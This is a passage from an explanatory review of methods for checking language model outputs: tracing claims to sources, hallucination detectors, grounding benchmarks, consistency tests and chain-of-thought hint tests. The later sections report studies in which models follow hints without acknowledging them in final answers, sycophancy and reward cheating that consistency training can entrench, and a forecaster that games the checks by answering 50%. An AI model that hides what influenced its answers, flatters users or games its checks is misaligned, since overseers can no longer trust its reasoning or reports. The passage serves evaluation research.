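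### VeriTrail: where an error enters

Many systems handle long documents in stages. A model might summarise each part of a 300-page agreement and then summarise the summaries. If the final summary gives the wrong notice period, comparing it with the agreement reveals the error but not the step that introduced it.

VeriTrail traces each claim backwards. It starts with the texts that the model used to write the final output, here the summaries of the parts. A language model selects the sentences that bear on the claim and returns their identification numbers, along with a summary of them. The program discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so every selected sentence comes from those texts. The language model then decides whether the evidence fully supports the claim, does not fully support it or is inconclusive. If the claim has support, VeriTrail moves back to the texts used to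 produce that evidence and repeats the process until it reaches the original source.

Suppose the summary of Part 4 gives the period as 30 days, but the clause in Part 4 requires 60. The summary supports the claim but the clause does not, so the error probably arose when the model summarised Part 4. In general, VeriTrail finds the last round in which the claim was fully supported before the final verdict of "not fully supported", and reports the stage that produced that round's evidence.

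The setting *q* determines how many rounds in a row must end in "not fully supported" before VeriTrail stops checking a claim. With *q* = 1, it stops after the first such verdict. A higher value costs more to run but gives VeriTrail a chance to correct a mistaken verdict.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. People had labelled whether the source supported each claim. VeriTrail used GPT-4o. The table shows the share of unsupported claims that each method caught, and the share of its flags that were right:

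| Method | Books: caught | Books: flags that were right | News: caught | News: flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 86.5% | 44.1% | 89.8% | 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 70.8% | 75.6% | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| Search for similar passages, then a judge | 69.8% | 39.6% | 57.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole source | 31.2% | 33.7% | 70.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with as much of the source as fits | 17.7% | 68.0% | 29.1% | 60.7% |
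| AlignScore | 61.5% | 26.8% | 41.7% | 20.8% |

When GPT-4.1 mini judged claims against an entire book, it missed more than four fifths of the unsupported ones, although newer models may handle long texts better. VeriTrail's main advantage seems to be the way it selects evidence. In a test on about a third of the claims, replacing that step with a search by embedding similarity made results worse on both datasets. Tracing claims through the intermediate texts helped with the news articles but not with the books.

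False alarms add up over a long text, as they do for the guards that read contracts in pieces. With *q* = 3, VeriTrail wrongly flagged 3.6% of the supported claims about books, and the average summary contained about 33 claims. If the false alarms were independent, VeriTrail would wrongly flag at least one claim in about 70% of fully faithful summaries of that length.

The human labels cover only the claims in the final output, so these figures measure how well VeriTrail detects errors but not how often it correctly identifies the step where an error arose.

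### Scientist QA: the value of evidence

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much easier errors are to detect with the right evidence. Its test, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions. Each describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a question might offer Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi and describe a physicist who did not formulate special relativity.

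Four model families, each tested at two levels of reasoning, chose the wrong scientist in 2.5 to 37.2% of cases when given only the two names. When the prompt also included both scientists' profiles, the error rate was at most 3.4%, and six of the eight configurations made no errors. Many of the original errors were not due to missing knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning got 699 questions wrong, but for 61% of them it correctly answered separate questions about both scientists.

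The researchers then compared ways of detecting errors by a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Evidence available to the check | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy | None | 0.528 to 0.580 |
| Three detectors based on internal states | None | 0.569 to 0.657 |
| MiniCheck, an entailment classifier, on one candidate | Full profiles | 0.809 |
| MiniCheck, comparing both candidates | Full profiles | 0.987 |

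Hu and colleagues warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because MiniCheck had information that the other methods lacked. The gap reflects the value of that evidence more than the merits of the methods.

The evidence was also unusually good because the researchers had written the questions from these same profiles. The deciding fact was always available, whereas an ordinary system has to find it first. The best result also depends on having two candidates, because an answer is probably wrong if the rejected scientist's profile fits the description better. An open question such as "How much notice must I give?" has no second candidate, so 0.809 is probably a better guide to what a check could achieve there. The two MiniCheck figures fell to 0.717 and 0.926 on the questions where the model demonstrably knew the relevant facts about both scientists.

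### Reading attention and activations

Another approach is to look inside a model for signs that it used the source. In most language models, *attention heads* carry information from one token to another, and *feed-forward layers* hold much of what the model learned in training. ReDeEP, a method that *InterpDetect* adapts, computes one score for each of these components.

The external context score measures use of the source. For each attention head, the program finds the source passage *c* that received the most attention while the model processed a sentence *r* of the answer. It then compares their embeddings, *e(r)* and *e(c)*:

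ECS = cos(*e(r)*, *e(c)*)

The cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The parametric knowledge score measures how much the model draws on memory. It compares the model's predicted probabilities for the next token before and after a feed-forward layer, and a large change suggests that the layer added something learned in training. An answer with a low cosine and a high parametric knowledge score is suspect.

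Tan, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on these scores, computed with Qwen3-0.6B. It flagged 90% of that model's unsupported answers and 94% of those from GPT-4.1 mini, more than most of the judges, but only 63 to 64% of its flags were correct. The scores can also miss a wrong number. A sentence that wrongly states 30 days' notice may still attend to the correct clause and resemble it closely, which gives it a high external context score.

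#### Transfer to new data

Activation-based detectors can learn to recognise the task instead of the error, much as input-only checks can rely on shortcuts in the question. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined results on RAGTruth, a set of model answers that people labelled for unsupported content. RAGTruth covers question answering, summarisation and turning structured data into prose. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the structured-data answers contained unsupported content, compared with 52% in question answering and 46% in summarisation.

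ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.733 in one version and 0.746 in another, but a rule that flags every structured-data answer and no others reached 0.712. On individual tasks, the first version scored only 0.636 for question answering, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for structured data, where it did worse than chance. Most of its overall score therefore seems to come from distinguishing between tasks.

Dubanowska and colleagues then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and applied them to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. All five methods, including linear probes, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. A linear probe had scored about 0.80 on RAGTruth.

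*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) separates the detector from the model that wrote the answer. A small open model reads the source, question and answer, and a classifier uses its attention and activations plus a few other signals, including an entailment classifier's score. The method also works for answers from closed models. Across seven small models, the best AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.81 to 0.84. These scores pool the same three tasks, so they may partly reflect differences between tasks.

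On LLM-AggreFact, which was held back from training, the detectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) was 67 to 70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck, a dedicated entailment classifier. For six to nine of the 18 signals, values that had indicated an error in training now indicated a supported claim. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to the length of the sources. They had cut the training sources to 1,200 characters, while those in LLM-AggreFact averaged about 3,000. They expect retraining on longer texts to close most of the gap.

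#### Question-answer decomposition

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, propose a remedy for poor transfer. They take the model's activations at the last token of the question, *h*_Q, and at the last token of the answer, *h*_A. From the answer's activations they subtract the part that points in the same direction as the question's:

*v* = *h*_A − ((*h*_A · *h*_Q) / ‖*h*_Q‖²) *h*_Q

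For example, if *h*_Q is (1, 1) and *h*_A is (3, 1), the fraction is 4/2 = 2, and *v* is (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1). This remainder is at right angles to *h*_Q. The idea is that much of the difference between subjects lies along the question's direction, so a classifier trained on *v* should depend less on the subject.

The researchers trained classifiers on three sets of general questions and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Across four models, the new method had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.78, which was 11 to 19 points above the best older probe for each model. A version that also kept the question's activations did better when training and test questions came from the same set, but worse on BioASQ.

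The new method's gain over simpler features is smaller. For Qwen3-14B, a classifier that used only the question's activations reached 0.711 on BioASQ, compared with 0.767 for the new method, so much of what transfers may be an ability to predict which questions are hard. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, joining the question's and answer's activations gave 0.761, compared with 0.775. Yao and colleagues also tested transfer to only one subject and measured whether answers to factual questions were correct, so their results don't show that the method would distinguish supported from unsupported claims about a contract.

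### Grounding benchmarks

Grounding benchmarks use the same kinds of checks to compare models. FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) has 1,719 examples, each with instructions, a document and a request. Three language models judge first whether a response adequately addresses the request and then whether the document supports the response. The benchmark averages their verdicts.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*'s December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score among the leading models, at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. Gemini 3 Pro answered questions from memory much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro (76.4% to 63.2%) but was worse at staying within a supplied document, so greater knowledge does not guarantee better grounding.

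The company Vectara runs another benchmark, in which models summarise documents and a detector looks for unsupported content. Vectara has replaced the original documents with a larger and harder set. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reports a May 2026 snapshot in which the rate of unsupported content was 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

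These rates include the detector's own mistakes, so a gap of 0.2 points between two models means little. Vectara's detector is a fine-tuned classifier called HHEM. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that such classifiers struggle on FaithBench, a set of difficult summaries with human labels. It presents an alternative, FaithJudge, which gives a judge several other responses to the same document, along with the errors that people found in them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) finds that this judge agrees with people notably more often than earlier automatic methods. The approach suits a benchmark, where many models summarise the same document, but is less useful for a contract that nobody has checked before.

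### Errors that agree with the source

A grounding check accepts a false answer if it matches the source. This can happen when the source is out of date, such as a contract that the parties later amended, or when its text contains an error, such as a "60" that scanning software misread as "90". VeriTrail has the same limit by design, because it treats the original documents as true and never identifies them as the origin of an error.

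An answer that misleads by omission can pass too. Suppose the contract allows termination on 60 days' notice, but only after the first year. The answer "You can terminate on 60 days' notice" omits the condition that matters most to a user in the third month. A check that extracts claims from the answer may find support for every one of them, because the answer makes no claim about the first year.

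Catching omissions requires a comparison in the other direction, from the source to the answer. Sigloch and Benzmüller's system does this, and missing statements were the hardest errors for it to find. When the model leaves out a detail, the program has no sentence to compare and must infer the absence from a lack of good matches. The comparison is easier to interpret for their damage reports, which should contain all the important facts entered into the system. A summary or short answer should leave out most of the source, so the check would also need a way to determine which omissions matter to the user.

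An answer can be supported by its source and still fail to address the question. For example, "The contract contains a termination clause" may be true to the source, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the notice period. A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little, so a benchmark that measured only support would reward evasive answers. FACTS Grounding therefore disqualifies responses that do not adequately address the request, even if they are factually correct. To apply this rule, a judge must compare the answer with the question as well as with the document.

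Finally, an answer can match the source without having come from it. Metropolitansky and Larson describe how this could happen in a process with several steps. An early summary omits a well-known fact, and the model later restores it from memory. The original document then supports the final claim, but the summaries don't. With *q* = 1, VeriTrail would flag the claim. With a higher *q*, it could continue to the original document and accept the claim. Either verdict is defensible, depending on whether the user wants to know if the model relied on the document or only if the document supports the claim. When a single prompt contains the whole source, a checker has no intermediate texts with which to tell the two apart.

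## Consistency across related inputs

A cross-input consistency check tests whether a model's answers to different questions are related as they should be. Unlike a grounding check, it doesn't need a source. For example, nobody can look up the correct probability of an event in 2028, but it may still be clear how the probabilities of two such events should be related.

### Metamorphic relations

Software testers call this method *metamorphic testing*. Suppose a program should compute squares and the tester doesn't know the square of 37.3. The tester can run the program on 37.3 and −37.3 and report a fault if the results differ. The rule behind the test is a *metamorphic relation*, which has the form

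*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*xₙ*))

If the inputs are related by *R*ᵢ, the outputs must be related by *R*ₒ. Here *R*ᵢ is that one number is the negative of the other, and *R*ₒ is that the outputs are equal. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a relation as a necessary condition of correctness. A correct program always satisfies it, but so do some incorrect ones, such as a program that returns the fourth power.

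For the contract question, the output relation could be one of these:

- *Equivalence.* "How much notice must I give?" and "How far ahead must I tell the other party?" should get the same period.
- *Required difference.* "Does the contract require at least 60 days' notice?" and "Does it require less than 60 days' notice?" should get opposite answers.
- *A logical or numerical constraint.* If the contract requires at least 60 days, it also requires at least 45. If the user gives notice ten days later, the earliest end date moves by ten days.

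A model that consistently takes the period to be 30 days passes all of these tests.

### 561,000 tests on three models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks. Most require equivalent outputs. The researchers implemented 36 of the relations and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. They ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, each comparing a model's answers to an original input and an altered one.

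*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a testing tool and gives an example from GPT-4o. The passage said that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asked which features glaciers form. The model answered "unknown", which is correct because the passage doesn't say. When the tool added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque". The test detected the conflict without being given the correct answer.

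On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of tests. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2. It varied much more between relations, from almost zero for a rule about chains of implication to 80% for a rule that swapping two entities should reverse the relationship between them. All three models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The original inputs came from datasets with known answers, so Cho and colleagues could compare the two kinds of test. These are approximate shares of all tests:

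| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The researchers emphasise the 11% because a test using only the known answers would have found nothing wrong in those cases. This figure is a share of all tests, although the paper's introduction describes it as a share of failures. The fault in these cases is probably in the answer to the altered input. A likely explanation for the larger group, the 27%, is that the model made the same mistake on both inputs.

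The table also shows that a single relation is poor at identifying wrong original answers. The tests flagged 10 of every 37 wrong answers (27%) and 11 of every 64 right ones (17%). For a pass-or-flag check, these rates give an AUROC of about 0.55. That figure somewhat understates the method's usefulness, since a flag on a right answer may have exposed a real error in the answer to the related input.

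### When the relation itself fails

Cho and colleagues inspected a sample of violations by hand and judged about 60% to be real faults and the rest to be false alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another.

The most common cause was an alteration that changed the input too much or too little. Under one relation, a misspelling should not affect the answer, but the program turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise its sentiment score. Paraphrasing a question about a contract can also change the correct answer. If "How much notice must I give?" becomes "How much notice will I get?", and the contract sets different periods for the two parties, the model should give different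 answers.

Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The program treated two free-text answers as equivalent if their similarity score was high enough, and it often failed to match "unknown" with an answer that meant the same thing. This caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. Some questions also have more than one right answer, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles I and Charles II.

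Repeating a failed test doesn't reliably separate real faults from false alarms, because rerunning a test doesn't fix a badly altered question. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times, and 28% failed all ten runs. Among the violations they had inspected, 21% of the real faults failed all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad alterations.

Even a real violation may be hard to act on. In ordinary software, a failed test leads developers to a particular piece of code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article from the same research group, points out that the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of parameters.

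### Answers that people cannot grade

Cho and colleagues could have used labelled data, but for some tasks no person knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for model errors on three such tasks.

The first was chess. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human, scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A person can't tell whether a score of 0.3 is right. But when no pawns are on the board and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same. In 200,000 random positions of this kind, it changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Another test compared Leela's scores before and after its own recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68%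 chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move had given White a chance of checkmate.

Such failures become rarer as the program gets stronger. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced them by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Testers may have to look for the rest deliberately. A method that kept modifying the most inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

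The second area was forecasting by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, but GPT-4's were off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of 175 pairs. GPT-4 strongly violated Bayes' rule, which requires *P*(*A* | *B*)*P*(*B*) to equal *P*(*B* | *A*)*P*(*A*), in 58.8% of 51 cases. In a test with paraphrases, random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations.

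The third was legal judgment, where experts disagree. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but granted it when the record was worse. They also tested a model that predicted whether the facts of a case showed a human rights violation. When they reworded the fact it weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

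In each of these cases, at least one answer must be wrong, but the check can't identify which. A model that passes has only avoided this kind of contradiction. If GPT-3.5 had refused bail to everyone, it would have passed the bail test perfectly.

### What an inconsistent pair of probabilities proves

With probabilities, the size of a violation sets a minimum on the size of the error. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, and let *q* be the event's correct probability. The first forecast is off by |0.7 − *q*|. The second should have been 1 − *q*, so it is off by |0.5 − (1 − *q*)|, which equals |*q* − 0.5|. The two errors are therefore the distances from *q* to 0.7 and to 0.5. They must add up to at least 0.2, the distance between those two points, wherever *q* is. In general, for forecasts *a* and *b*,

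|*a* − *q*| + |*b* − (1 − *q*)| ≥ |*a* + *b* − 1|

At least one of the two forecasts is thus wrong by 0.1 or more, and nobody has to know *q* to establish this.

For a consistent pair of forecasts, such as 0.7 and 0.3, the minimum error is zero, but the check doesn't measure the actual error. Both forecasts are exactly right if *q* is 0.7, but each is off by 0.65 if *q* is 0.05. A model that gives 1 to an impossible event and 0 to its negation is consistent, even though both forecasts have the largest possible error.

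One could repair the inconsistent pair by averaging the two implied probabilities of the event, 0.7 and 0.5, which gives 0.6 for the event and 0.4 for its negation. The effect on the squared errors is

(0.7 − *q*)² + (0.5 − *q*)² = 2(0.6 − *q*)² + 0.02

The left side is the total before the repair and 2(0.6 − *q*)² is the total after it, so the repair always removes 0.02. If *q* is 0.1, the total falls only from 0.52 to 0.50. The remaining 0.50 comes from an error that both forecasts share, which comparing them cannot reveal.

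*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) extends this reasoning to larger sets of forecasts with a test based on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. The test treats the model's stated probabilities as prices at which it must trade bets. Suppose the model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. A bettor sells it a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, for 70 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't, for 50 cents. The model pays $1.20 and gets back exactly $1. According to the theorem, a set of probabilities obeys the laws of probability if and only if no combination of bets guarantees a loss. A computer can search efficiently for the bettor's best combination, so one calculation covers every probability law that applies to the set. Andrews stresses that a model can pass this test with arbitrary beliefs.

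### Consistency in later forecasters

If more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, consistency could help people choose between them before any outcome is known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten relations. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee against the model under a standard market rule. For an event and its negation, the profit is

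*V* = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

which is about 0.043 for 0.7 and 0.5. The researchers counted anything from 0.01 upwards as a failure, roughly the value for 0.5 and 0.6. By this standard o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of questions taken from forecasting websites.

Paleka and colleagues then compared each model's violations with its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts once the outcomes were known. The correlation varied widely with the relation being checked. For the check that *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*) equals *P*(*A* and *B*), it was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 and −0.36, respectively. The study covered few forecasters, and part of the correlation may reflect that stronger models do better on both measures.

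Newer models can still contradict themselves when they answer related questions in separate conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on similar checks. That study compared probabilities for the possible outcomes of a single event, and a model can more easily make those probabilities consistent if it considers the outcomes together.

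The way researchers obtain a model's probabilities also affects how consistent they are. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used questions with three possible labels, only one of them correct, and asked separately whether a given label was right and whether it was not right. The two probabilities should total 1. Over 480 such pairs, Qwen3.8-27B's missed that total by 0.293 on average when the researchers read them from the model's first token, and by 0.122 when the model stated them as numbers. With the first method, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs. Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, had an average gap of 0.064, about five times what its variation between identical requests would produce, so its violations are also mostly not noise. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5 passed the negation check almost perfectly.

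### The proposal to train for self-consistency

If inconsistency proves error, an obvious next step is to train it away. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers should do this in general, instead of fixing one kind of failure at a time. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss a failure that appears only when two answers are compared. The proposal adds a function *φ* that scores a group of answers together, for example 0 if they stand in the right relation and −1 if they don't. Training then maximises

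*L*(*θ*) + *λ* E[*φ*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*, *y*₁, …, *yₙ*)]

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *L* is the ordinary training objective, E is the average over the model's sampled answers, and *λ* sets the weight of consistency.

Pres and colleagues describe eight case studies:

| Case study | What should fit together |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Answers to one question from users with different stated preferences |
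| Factual consistency | A newly learned fact and the model's answers about whatever it implies or rules out |
| Causal mechanisms | The model's account of its internal workings and the effect of altering its activations |
| Chain-of-thought faithfulness | The reasons the model gives and its behaviour when those factors change |
| Calibration | The stated chance of success and the share of sampled answers that are right |
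| Self-red-teaming | A prompt the model proposes as an attack on itself and its response to that prompt |
| Hypothesis generation | A rule the model states and the data the rule should explain |
| Learning from AI feedback | The model's rating of its own answer and its tendency to give that answer |

The first two checks compare ordinary answers with one another. The rest compare the model's statements about an answer, a rule or itself with particular cases. Only calibration requires the correct answers.

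The main argument for the proposal is that it is often easier to specify how two answers should be related than to write each correct answer, and a language model can judge many of these relations. Pres and colleagues accept that a model might satisfy *φ* by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they want to combine consistency with training that rewards helpful and specific answers.

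### What training on a check does to the check

A more basic objection is that training on a check can destroy its value as evidence. In the contract example, a developer might train the model to give the same answer with and without the user's remark about 30 days. The model could learn to pass the check by answering 60 both times or 30 both times.

Suppose that before training, 90% of accurate pairs of answers pass a check and 30% of inaccurate pairs do. An accurate pair is then three times as likely to pass as an inaccurate one. If training raises both rates to 99%, the two kinds of pair are equally likely to pass, so a pass is no longer evidence of accuracy. A violation would still prove an error, but violations would be rare.

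Some experiments suggest that models can improve on a check without becoming more accurate or more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and results on Bayes' rule did not improve. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to related questions until they are consistent. It became more consistent on the relations used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other relations nor its accuracy reliably improved. They also note that a forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to every question.

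Consistency training can make an existing fault worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained open models to misbehave, then applied seven methods of consistency training. Cheating on tasks to obtain a reward decreased in 63% of runs, but sycophancy decreased in only 25%. One method trains a model to repeat its answer to a neutral prompt when a biasing cue is added. It raised sycophancy by 10 percentage points on average. The models were already sycophantic, so their answers to the neutral prompts often contained the fault the training was meant to remove. Earlier work on ordinary models had found that the method helped.

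The increase in sycophancy was large in Llama base models (19.8 points on average) but close to zero in the versions trained to follow instructions, which are nearer to what most people use. These results therefore don't show that consistency training usually backfires. Some of the improvement in other faults had little to do with consistency, since training a model on its own answers without selecting them for agreement reduced reward cheating in 70% of runs.

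Improved consistency is still useful evidence when the model wasn't trained for it. Andrews cites a study in which researchers rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. Developers who train on consistency could keep some relations out of training and test only on those. As a further safeguard, Paleka and colleagues suggest training against an adversary that keeps generating new checks the model is likely to fail.

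## Testing explanations by changing the input

An explanation implies something about how the answer would change if the input changed, as in the earlier test of editing the contract's termination clause. Anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun the model can check whether the answer changes that way, without knowing the correct answer.

Researchers have built three kinds of test on this idea:

- *Hint tests* add a cue to the prompt, such as the user's remark about 30 days. If the cue changes the answer, the explanation should mention it.
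- *Counterfactual edits* change something that the explanation gives as a reason, such as the clause.
- *Prediction tests* ask an observer how the model will answer a related question. A good explanation should make the observer's predictions more accurate.

All three change only the prompt. Edits to the reasoning itself are a separate method.

### Hint tests

A hint test asks a model the same question with and without a hint, usually one that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, a judge or a keyword search checks whether the explanation mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes how Turpin's team told models which answer the user favoured, or gave them worked examples in which the right answer was always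 A. These hints changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

### The choice of denominator

Such percentages depend on which cases the researchers count. Suppose they add hints to 200 multiple-choice questions, and the model switches to the hinted answer on 60. Of the explanations for those 60 answers, 15 mention the hint. Ten of the 60 switches would have happened by chance.

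The researchers can use a control, such as adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt instead of a hint, to estimate how many answers switch to the hinted option by chance. If 30 answers change and they spread evenly over the three other options, about 10 will match the option the hint would have named.

| Cases counted | Hint mentioned | Hint not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hinted questions | 15/200 = 7.5% | 45/200 = 22.5% followed the hint silently |
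| The 60 switches | 15/60 = 25% | 45/60 = 75% |
| The estimated 50 switches that the hint caused | 15/50 = 30% | 35/50 = 70% |

The 7.5% is a poor measure of faithfulness, because on 140 questions the model did not switch answers and had no influence to report. The 22.5% is more useful because it measures how often a user would get the hinted answer without any warning, although up to 10 of those 45 cases are due to chance.

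The 30% rate is correct only if all 15 mentions belong to switches the hint caused. The control shows how many switches happened by chance, but not which ones. In the extreme case, 10 of the 15 mentions accompany chance switches, and the rate falls to 5/50, or 10%.

The numerator should also include only explanations for answers that switched, because a model can mention a hint and reject it. If the researchers had found the 15 mentions among all 200 explanations, and six of them came with answers that did not switch, the rate among switches would be 9/60, or 15%.

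*CRoS* (2026) reduces these problems by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by counting only switches to the hinted wrong answer. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to produce that answer by chance.

The denominator also affects comparisons between models. A model that switches its answer on only 4 of 200 questions and mentions the hint in one of those cases has the same 25% mention rate among switches, but it follows the hint without mentioning it 3 times instead of 45.

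### Results for twelve open-weight models

Young tested six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five kinds of hint add text to the prompt. The sixth reorders the options to put the target answer first, and it rarely changed a model's answer.

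The text hints produced 10,276 switches, in about a third of the runs that used them. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace presented the answer as depending on the hint. Young also used a second method, which accepted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor said" and passed the rest to three other judges.

| What the hint claims | Switches | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by the second method |
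|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All text hints | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

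By the Sonnet judge's count, the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. Many traces evidently name the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. Some models' ranks also change greatly between the two methods, although Young describes the ranking as stable. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh by the Sonnet judge and first by the second method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth.

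DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, compared with 39% in the one by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader standard of acknowledgment. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single hint-test percentage unless they also know which hints were used and how acknowledgment was judged. Young also counts every switch to the hinted answer as influence, without subtracting switches that would happen by chance.

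### Thinking text and final answers

A reasoning model produces thinking text and then a final answer, and it may mention a hint in one but not the other. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both parts for keywords in 10,506 hint-following responses from the same experiment:

| Where keywords for the hint appear | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
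| Both | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The mention rate would be about 88% if measured in the thinking text and about 33% if measured in the final answers of the same responses. The gap varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B used the keywords in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 final answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, only 19.6% of responses had the keywords in the thinking text but not in the final answer.

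In *Lie to Me*, Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression of what the models had recognised. At least part of it has a simpler explanation. The prompts told the models to select exactly one option, and a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not that reasoning involves a hint. The keywords can also match by accident. "Consistent" counts as a mention of the earlier conversation, so "this is consistent with option B" would qualify. Such matches are more likely in the thinking text because it is usually much longer than the final answer.

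### Preferences in messages and tool results

Most of these hints directly state which answer to choose. An AI agent may instead find a user's preference in emails or notes that it retrieves with a tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, using 5,000 prompts with a cue and 100 without.

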